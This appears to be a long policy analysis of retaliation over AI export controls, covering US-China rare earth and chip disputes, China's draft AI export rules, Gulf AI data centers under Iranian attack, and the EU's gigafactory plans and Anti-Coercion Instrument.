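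The second attempt began on April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs. China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which make magnets strong enough for car motors and missiles. Exporters had to tell the ministry who would use the goods, which made rerouting much harder. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week.

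China promised in the tariff truce of May 12 to suspend such measures, but it issued licenses slowly. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane. The two sides met in London in June and agreed to undo both sets of restrictions. In July Washington lifted the software controls and promised licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 was part of the agreement on magnets.

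The dispute resumed on September 29, when the United States adopted the affiliates rule that brought Nexperia under its export restrictions. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Rare earths for the most advanced chips would need case-by-case approval, so Beijing could have interfered with factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

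Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year and paused the gallium ban. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended two other measures.

| American measure | Adopted | After China's rare earth controls |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Promise of licenses in July 2025 |
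| Controls on chip-design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| Extension of the Entity List to affiliates | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 |
| Port fees on Chinese ships | October 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 |
| Core controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | From October 2022 | Kept |

Some of these concessions are better evidence than others. Washington had restricted the software to get rare earths moving again, so lifting the restriction only returned both sides to where they had been. The H20 decision also followed heavy lobbying by Nvidia. The affiliates rule is the clearest case, because China expanded its controls ten days after the rule appeared and the two governments then suspended both measures together. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Washington extended the suspensions of the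 affiliates rule and the shipping measures in November 2026.

China therefore won relief from recent American measures but not from the older chip controls that hurt it most, and it kept its April licensing system. This was a strong result for retaliation, and the earlier condition p × V > C helps explain it. C was small because the United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024. The harm was far larger because a car factory cannot run without a magnet that costs a few dollars.

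Using the leverage also encourages buyers to find substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new refineries and magnet plants take years to build. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials were still complaining of short deliveries in September 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes a further two-month pause on the October controls, which China can still threaten to enforce.

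### Limits on each other's models

The United States and China can take much less from each other by restricting hosted models, because each already has little access to the other's. OpenAI has blocked users in China since 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. China requires public AI services to register with its internet regulator, which is not known to have approved an American chatbot. Some Chinese engineers used American models anyway. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from July 10, 2026. The ban is weak evidence of state retaliation, because it was one company's decision and Alibaba sells a rival product.

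Chinese open-weight models are a different matter because many American companies use them. In January 2025 Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' devices, and other states followed. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned all AI imports from China, but Congress did not pass it. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, but no general ban appears to have followed.

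Such a ban would not reach every downloaded copy, but it could be effective against most businesses, because they run open models through American cloud companies, which would have to remove them. The ban would hurt these American customers, while the Chinese developer would lose little direct income because it gives the weights away. It would therefore be poor retaliation against China, although it might protect American developers from cheap competition.

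Beijing was considering its own limits at the same time. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their best models, both open and closed. The talks also covered unreleased models. Officials discussed bringing the theft or transfer of protected AI technology under the national security law and controlling who may fund AI startups.

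Parts of this plan predate the US order of June 12. In May a panel of experts proposed that developers should only have to register basic open-source tools, that advanced technology should go through a security review, and that the most sensitive models should stay in China or remain unreleased. In April China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. The June order may have sped up the process, but it cannot have started it. Chinese officials also feared that Washington would use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software, which gave them a security reason to keep similar abilities at home.

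The draft rules of October 16 were milder than the July reports suggested. They would add 40 technologies to China's catalog of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 entries that China would prohibit and 26 that it would restrict. For AI, the main provisions work like this:

- China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on its most sensitive national data, as well as agents built for defense or critical infrastructure.
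- It could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.
- It would also restrict some techniques for designing AI and memory chips.
- Technology already in the public domain would stay outside the rules, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

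Kimi K3 is above the size limit but already public, so the draft should not cover it. A successor of the same size might need a license before Moonshot AI could publish it. Foreigners could still use that successor through a website or an app, because the draft exempts online access. The June order did nearly the reverse, stopping foreigners from using hosted models. The draft would also make open-weight models a weaker hedge against losing access. A hospital in Nairobi that could have downloaded the newest Chinese model would instead have to send its requests to a Chinese company, and Beijing could end that access at any time.

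The commerce ministry presented the draft as a routine revision aimed at no particular country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters it could be a response to Western sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. The draft looks more like a routine revision than retaliation, since it names no American measure and offers no terms for withdrawing the controls. Chinese developers also want foreign customers, and the exemptions mostly protect that business.

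Only a small part of this has taken effect. According to AsiaOne, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since October 16, while the new catalog entries remained proposals open for comment until November 15. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to open-source their models and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

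### China's answer to the November rule

Beijing reacted more sharply to the US rule on remote access to chips than to an earlier tightening of chip controls. In June, the commerce ministry responded to that tightening only by urging Washington to correct its practices. On November 17, it promised countermeasures to the remote access rule if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

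Two days later the rule took effect, and Xi met Trump for an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that both men promised stable relations but left the chip dispute unresolved. On November 24 China's ministry extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, which was due to end on November 27, to January 27, 2027. The Straits Times points out that Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the pause lapse. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the separate ban on exports for American military use remains in place. Also on November 24, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. China is not known to have taken any countermeasure against the rule by early December.

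The rule could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. China's losses will depend on enforcement, which will probably stay unclear until the mid-February deadline for existing operators. Beijing can therefore wait to see the losses before choosing a response. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told reporters that China was showing patience and had "many options".

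Retaliating now would also risk what China won in 2025. If China restored its rare earth controls, Washington could bring back the affiliates rule, which would reach far more Chinese companies than the rule on rented chips. Each side has suspended measures against the other, most of which are due to return on January 10 unless the governments extend the truce again. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University describes Beijing as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

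Personal and domestic politics may matter just as much. Xi has a Communist Party congress to prepare for in 2027. Trump had just lobbied for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, which Chinese officials could take as a sign that he still favored selling chips to China. The Straits Times found no evidence that Huang's return caused the extension, which Beijing had probably planned already. The restraint has lasted less than three weeks, and the vow of November 17 still stands.

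### The inputs that American allies hold

Several American allies control inputs that may be harder to replace than rare earths. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of leading chips. SK Hynix and Samsung produce roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires. If Korean memory disappeared, the cost of the same benefit would rise to 2.24 times its old level, according to the earlier formula with an elasticity of 3. The shock would be worse at first because Micron, the American supplier, has no spare capacity.

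These inputs are hard to use against the United States because most AI chips that American companies buy are made in Taiwan, so much of the equipment, memory and photoresist goes there. If the Netherlands banned shipments of lithography machines to the United States, it would hurt Intel and TSMC's new plants in Arizona but not Nvidia's main source of chips. To reach Nvidia, the Dutch would have to restrict shipments to Taiwan, which has cut nobody off from AI, or write a rule that still applies when the finished chips are exported. The United States has such a rule and China drafted one in October 2025, but a middle power would struggle to make TSMC choose between it and the United States.

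Withholding chipmaking machines, like withholding chips, takes a long time to do harm because factories keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands could make the harm come sooner by stopping ASML's engineers from servicing machines abroad.

The United States could respond quickly by withholding American components. The light sources in ASML's most advanced machines come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and ASML builds other modules in Connecticut. If the United States stopped exporting these parts, ASML could not finish its machines for any customer. Washington has also pressed the Dutch by claiming jurisdiction over some foreign-made equipment. The Dutch have refused licenses to export the most advanced machines to China since 2019 and have required licenses for some older ones since 2023.

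Xinhua's *China willing to promote trade in dual-use items with EU* (2026) reports that in October China's commerce ministry promised to keep easing rare earth licenses for the EU and asked for help with important licensing cases in return. The ministry did not say which cases, but chipmaking equipment is an obvious candidate. The Dutch government might therefore gain something from Beijing if it quarreled with Washington over AI, but it would anger the ally that guarantees its defense and supplies parts to ASML, its most valuable company.

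South Korea is even more constrained. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China on American equipment and need American permission to keep supplying them. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission with one-year approvals, which give it a regular opportunity to retaliate. The United States also stations about 28,500 troops in South Korea. American demand for memory is earning both companies enormous profits, so an export ban would lose Korea some of its best business and send customers to Micron.

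Governments have used limits on chip exports against weaker opponents. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa offered to talk. Japan used similar controls against a stronger opponent, South Korea, in July 2019. During a dispute over wartime labor, it tightened controls on exports of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and a third chipmaking chemical. South Korean factories kept running, and the government funded domestic substitutes. South Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, and Japan lifted the last of the controls in 2023.

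Japan has even less room to retaliate against the United States, because it is already under pressure from China. In 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses, including rare earths, that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. In Xinhua's *China's position on safeguarding industrial, supply chains of critical minerals unchanged* (2026), a reporter asks China's foreign ministry how these limits affect American supply chains. Japan needs American military protection and American help finding other sources of rare earths. If it withheld photoresists over an AI restriction, it would be in a dispute with the United States as well as China.

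## The Gulf's data centers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer American AI companies electricity, land and money, and want advanced chips in return. They have no export comparable to ASML's machines or Korean memory that they could withhold. But if they build what they have announced, they will host some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States, and few other host states would have as much American-run compute under their jurisdiction.

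### What stands and what is planned

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data center business, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and begun testing them before customers move in. As of early December 2026, buildings for 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity are finished, and none of it appears to be running. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

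Saudi Arabia is building data centers mainly through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up in May 2025. Humain is targeting 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Official figures put the capacity of all Saudi data centers, including ordinary ones, at 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021.

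| Project | Announced capacity | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW finished, in testing |
| Stargate UAE alone | 1 GW | The same 200 MW |
| Humain and DataVolt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Work begun on the first 100 MW |
| Humain site in Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender since October |
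| Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia | 84 MW | Planned |

The Oxagon and Riyadh entries come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia deal are for an American customer the companies have not named.

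Data centers need chips to operate, and Washington released them slowly. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this would fill about 100 megawatts in each country. By that ratio, the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi need about 70,000 chips, twice G42's allowance, and the whole campus would need about 1.75 million. Sources had told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might get 500,000 chips a year, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size.

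### The terms with the UAE

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* set out the two governments' bargain in May 2025. The United States would help launch the first gigawatt, under American security standards. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop American technology from leaking to others. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) adds that the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials said they were trying to keep their wider economic ties with China while "decoupling" from it in AI.

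G42 builds the campus, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate Stargate UAE there. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the compute is for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments are to check customers' identities together. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the official who would advise on retaliating against Washington also controls the campus's landlord. He could close the buildings without seizing them, but G42 would lose its rent.

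Washington went much further in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE would move into Country Group A:5, the favored category that includes America's closest allies. The agency gave the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has this status.

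Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reads the rule more narrowly, because anyone in the UAE who is not on an approved list still needs a license for advanced chips. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42
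- Subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies

G42's and Core42's approval ends on April 6, 2027 unless the agency gives further notice, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. To keep the approval, the two companies must "become US companies", which the rule does not define, or apply again. Just Security and Morgan Lewis are therefore both right, the first about how much G42 can buy for now and the second about how easily Washington could stop the purchases.

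Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. A sale would put the campus under American ownership, giving Washington a claim over its owner as well as its operators. Abu Dhabi could then threaten the campus as American property, but its loss of control seems to matter more, since the government can currently get its way there by calling its own national security adviser.

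### What happens to the models

No published term appears to guarantee that American models will stay available. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models, but he was describing computing capacity and cannot bind the Commerce Department.

The July upgrade would not have helped against an order like the one Anthropic received in June. That order reportedly rested in part on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, and Morgan Lewis points out that a place on the approved list does not override the license requirements in Part 744. If the department sent OpenAI a similar letter about a model running in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to stop serving even an Emirati ministry in the same city. If OpenAI complied, as Anthropic did, the UAE would have working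 chips but no lawful access to the model on them.

The UAE has a decent hedge, since its government agencies can now buy chips without a license, with no expiry date, and could run open-weight models on them, including the UAE's own Falcon. But since the June order it has also tied itself more closely to the American developer OpenAI, which signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November covering energy, investment and public services (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

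### Digital embassies

Both Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies" to reassure foreign customers. CSIS describes these as arrangements that let foreign governments and companies keep their data and systems under their own national law, wherever the machines are. If Kenya's tax authority stored its records in Abu Dhabi under such an arrangement, Kenyan courts would decide who could read the records.

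Estonia set the precedent in 2017 with a treaty that lets it keep copies of its state registers in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's police may not enter the Estonian server rooms without permission, and its courts may not seize the equipment. Saudi Arabia's 2025 draft law would allow several versions of this arrangement, from a data center reserved for one foreign government to a cloud service that keeps its customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

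A host that signs such an agreement gives up legal control of the server rooms but still physically controls everything around them, including the supply of electricity and cooling water and the fiber-optic cables. Cutting these off would breach the agreement. The host might have trouble excusing the breach as a countermeasure, because a state taking countermeasures must still respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises and archives. Nobody has tested whether a server hall counts as either.

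Digital embassies would also give host governments a reason not to retaliate. A government that shut a site full of other countries' records to punish Washington would start disputes with Kenya and every other country that had stored records there. Digital embassies would do much less to limit American power. If an American company ran the Kenyan servers, the CLOUD Act and US export controls would still apply to it.

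### Iran's strikes

In early March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was answering American and Israeli air strikes by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. In April its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. That summer, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. AWS services in the region were still disrupted in September.

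The war has mostly changed the plans rather than stopped them. Four people told Reuters, in the report The Straits Times published, that the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, although the first phase should go ahead at the current site. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. AWS was still due to open its Saudi cloud project in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

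Costs have gone up. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. It then assumes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, the return on building in the UAE probably falls below the return in the United States. For the $40 billion example site used earlier, the insurance would cost $200 million a year and the extra construction $1.2 billion. If the chips arrived on the old schedule and sat unused for six months, they would lose over $4 billion in value, though a careful owner would postpone the delivery.

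The strikes have also made the Gulf states more dependent on American protection, even though American bases and companies were part of the reason Iran attacked them. Gulf leaders had hoped that AI investment would give Washington a lasting reason to defend them. According to Just Security, the opposite has happened so far, since Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are suffering the consequences of a war that Washington chose. The redesign may still give the UAE more control over whatever it hosts, because an American company would struggle to remove its chips from a hall inside a mountain, behind Emirati air defenses, without the government's consent.

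### Should American compute be in the Gulf?

A Just Security article argues that Washington has given up control over compute for very little in return. The UAE renewed its promise to match investment in the United States, but it appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The article predicts that the UAE will gain influence over American AI policy. It also warns that model weights may become easier to steal because the US government now has less visibility and authority in the Gulf. It adds that the export licenses G42 no longer needs had let Washington limit Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. The November 2026 rule on remote access seems to close much of that gap, and Washington can use the rule's warning to countries that tolerate evasion to threaten Abu Dhabi.

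Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues for building data centers in the Gulf in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026). He says that Gulf capital and energy let the United States expand faster than it could alone, and that American chips and cloud software would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. If Washington refused, the Gulf states could still pursue their plans with Beijing, by a longer and harder route. After the strikes, he responded to calls to move AI out of the region in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), rejecting the view that nobody knows how to build such infrastructure in contested territory.

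China is a real alternative for models, because anyone can download Chinese open-weight ones. It mostly isn't one for chips, since only the United States can supply high-end ones at scale, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out. Soliman's warning about Beijing is therefore a weak reason to give the Gulf chips without conditions, although it may be a good reason not to cut off its access to models. His point about speed is stronger, because power is scarce in the United States and companies want to build now. But the Gulf's power is limited too. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

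### What each side could withhold

| Who | What it could withhold | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the state that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE or Saudi Arabia | Power or access at a data center | Hours | Lost rent, lost service for local users, frightened investors |
| UAE or Saudi Arabia | New investment in American AI | Months | Lost profits and influence in Washington |
| United States | Hosted models | Minutes | Lost sales |
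| United States | New chips, software and repairs | Months to years | Lost sales and a weaker partner |
| United States | Air defense and arms | Days, in wartime | Danger to its own bases and to oil supplies |

The Gulf states' fastest option would also damage them most. Owners could respond by not renewing their chips, which weakens the obsolescing bargain described earlier. The first 200 megawatts are also too small a share of American compute to matter much to Washington, though that would change if the planned gigawatts were running.

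Investment money gives the Gulf states better leverage today. Lee reports that regional funds have discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, and MGX, an Emirati AI investor, already has a stake in xAI. A fund can decline to invest without giving a reason, and a company that needs the money will argue the Gulf states' case to its own government.

The matching clause in the 2025 deal gives the UAE an unusually neat way to do this. The UAE must finance American data centers at least as large as its own, so if its cluster stopped growing for lack of chips, it would owe less. If Stargate UAE stayed at 200 megawatts, Abu Dhabi could argue that it no longer had to finance the other 800 megawatts in the United States. At $40 billion per gigawatt, as in the earlier example, that would be $32 billion, which the UAE could keep without breaking a promise.

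Saudi Arabia has less spare money to use this way. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state capital, so Humain is seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data center fund and plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, is trying to make other companies depend on Saudi Arabia in turn. He says Humain's planned venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some computing in Saudi data centers or set up a workforce in the kingdom.

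### If Washington cut them off

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both punished Canada in past disputes. In 2010, after Canada refused to give Emirati airlines more flights, the UAE expelled it from Camp Mirage, a military base near Dubai that supplied Canadian troops in Afghanistan. Canada still refused the flights. In 2018, after Canadian officials called for the release of jailed activists, Saudi Arabia froze new trade with Canada and withdrew thousands of students. It kept selling Canada oil, and Canada did not withdraw its criticism.

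The two Gulf states have been more careful with the United States. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on a $23 billion purchase of F-35 fighters and other American weapons, partly because of American demands over its use of Huawei equipment, and ordered 80 French fighters the same month. The UAE was within its rights to suspend the talks, and doing so did not affect American bases. Neither Gulf state is known to have retaliated over the June order on Anthropic's models, and the UAE got its upgrade within a month.

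Mertens's model also implies that the UAE and Saudi Arabia would each retaliate against an American sanction only a few percent of the time, because the American economy is more than 50 times the size of the UAE's and about 25 times Saudi Arabia's. The two states seem even less likely to seize an American-run data center or cut its power, because both need new chips and, since March, American help against Iranian missiles.

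If a cut-off hit everyone, as in June, the UAE would probably ask for an exemption and move some government work to open-weight models. It has good access in Washington. Just Security notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, months before the first chip approvals. If Washington cut off only the UAE for several months, there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the UAE would slow its American investments, and it would probably describe this as a commercial decision. It has already invested in a data center near Paris whose main customer will be Mistral, the French developer.

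Saudi Arabia is less likely to do even that. It has fewer American machines on its soil and less cash to withhold, and it still hopes for the status the UAE received in July. It would more likely buy more from whoever will sell, and Humain already works with several American suppliers besides Nvidia. But if an order covered every American company, the kingdom would need Chinese models and, eventually, Chinese chips. If China could export chips in quantity, both Gulf states would have much less to fear from Washington, and retaliation would become a more serious option.

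## Europe's data centers and trade powers

The European Union has a market of about 450 million people and a law for responding to economic pressure, but most of its 27 governments must agree before it can use that law. In Abu Dhabi, which has a much smaller market, one official can decide how the government responds to Washington. Britain and Norway set their own trade policy but have far less leverage than the EU.

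### Capacity now and the plan to triple it

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 15 percent of it in Europe, including Britain and Norway. Europe's data centers drew roughly 7 gigawatts on average, most of it for ordinary websites, storage and company software. The EU had a smaller share of AI compute, about 5 percent in Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large clusters, compared with three-quarters for the United States.

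In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, which requires growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. The IEA expected European data centers' electricity use to grow about 9 percent a year to 2030. Even if Europe tripled its use by 2030 and the rest of the world grew as the IEA expected, Europe's share of the world's data center electricity use would rise only from 15 to about 18 percent.

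For AI, the main project is a set of "gigafactories", very large computing sites that European developers could use to train frontier models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Each would be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest existing data centers, and together they would more than double the bloc's AI compute. For comparison, the site that Norway's Aker and Britain's Nscale announced near Narvik, in northern Norway, would draw 230 megawatts to run 100,000 Nvidia chips. Seven sites of that size would draw 1.6 gigawatts, about a third of what Abu Dhabi plans for one campus.

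Most of the money is uncertain. The plan assumes €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors, but governments had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened on July 30, 2026. The Commission estimated that each site would need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). That estimate looks low. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, the range in the Gulf and seizure examples, a 230-megawatt site costs $7 billion to $9 billion, and the planned €30 billion would pay for four or five sites.

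Governments will support the sites by buying computing time on them, which gives investors a guaranteed customer. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts Portugal's contribution to its bid at up to €200 million, which the EU would match. The two contributions together would cover at most a tenth of the Commission's minimum cost for one site, so private investors would carry most of the risk.

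In late October the organizers moved the deadline for bids on Europe's AI gigafactories from November 12 to December 3 because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of poor interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts often file late. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that on November 5 the organizers moved the deadline for one of the two lots again, to February 4, 2027, so that governments could find the money. The Nordic-Baltic group includes Nokia and Nscale and has chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia. With no winners yet, the first gigafactory is unlikely to be running before 2028.

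### Power, permits and American operators

European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report. The difference is a minor cost for an AI data center. Paying $150 per MWh instead of $50 would add an annual cost equal to about 2 percent of the site's price.

Getting connected to the grid is harder. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centers wait seven to ten years on average for a connection in the main hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, longer than the Commission has allowed for tripling capacity. In Ireland, data centers already use more than a fifth of all metered electricity. Developers therefore have good reason to consider building farther north, where power is cheaper and grids are less crowded.

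American companies operate much of Europe's existing data center capacity. Nobody publishes a full breakdown by operator, but three non-EU companies control more than 70 percent of the EU's cloud market. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would expand its European capacity by 40 percent in two years and run more than 200 data centers on the continent. Cloud market share doesn't measure who owns the buildings, because cloud companies rent much of their data center space, but two of the largest landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty, are also American.

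European governments therefore have plenty of American property within reach, but disrupting it would also hurt their own public services.

### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius. The EU had no quick way to respond, and in 2023 it adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*), which works in five steps.

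| Step | Who acts | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
| Decide whether it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, and assess whether a response is needed | Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt a response | Commission, with a committee of member states | None |
| Wait before the response applies | Commission sets the date | 3 months |

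Anyone with evidence, including a company or a trade union, can ask the Commission to start the process. A qualified majority in the Council means 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The committee in the fourth step votes by the same majority. If the committee reaches no majority for or against, the Commission can go to an appeal committee. It may then proceed unless a qualified majority there objects.

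The process takes about 15 months if each step uses its normal time limit. If the Commission had started on June 12, the day Anthropic received its order, the Council could have taken until December 21 just to decide whether the order was coercion, though access returned on July 1. The Commission can move faster, and in urgent cases it can skip the final warning to the other state, but it cannot skip the Council.

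If the EU got that far, the Commission could choose from many measures, including tariffs, export restrictions and limits on intellectual property rights. In a dispute over AI, it would probably look first at services, public contracts and investment. It could limit sales of American cloud or AI services, exclude American suppliers from public tenders or mark down their bids, and restrict new American investment in data centers.

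American companies mostly sell through European subsidiaries, and the Commission may restrict those only if the response would otherwise fail, for instance because companies could get around it. If a measure affects permits, the Commission must start with future applications, then consider pending ones, and go further only in exceptional cases. A planned American data center is therefore much easier to target than a working one. None of the listed measures lets the EU take over a data center.

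By law, the response cannot exceed the injury to the EU. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), written a week into the June cut-off, described the economic harm as modest because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, as were open-weight models only months behind. The law would have justified only a small response to the 18-day outage, but it would justify a much larger one if every American model were cut off for a year.

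### Why an export control may not count as coercion

Under the regulation, a foreign measure is coercion only if its purpose is to make the EU or a member state take, stop or refrain from some action. The June order contained no demand on Europe. The Commission and the Council must also consider whether the other state has a legitimate, internationally recognized concern, and the preamble gives maintaining peace and security as an example. Washington would say that it was keeping a tool for cyberattacks away from adversaries, and the Commission would struggle to prove otherwise.

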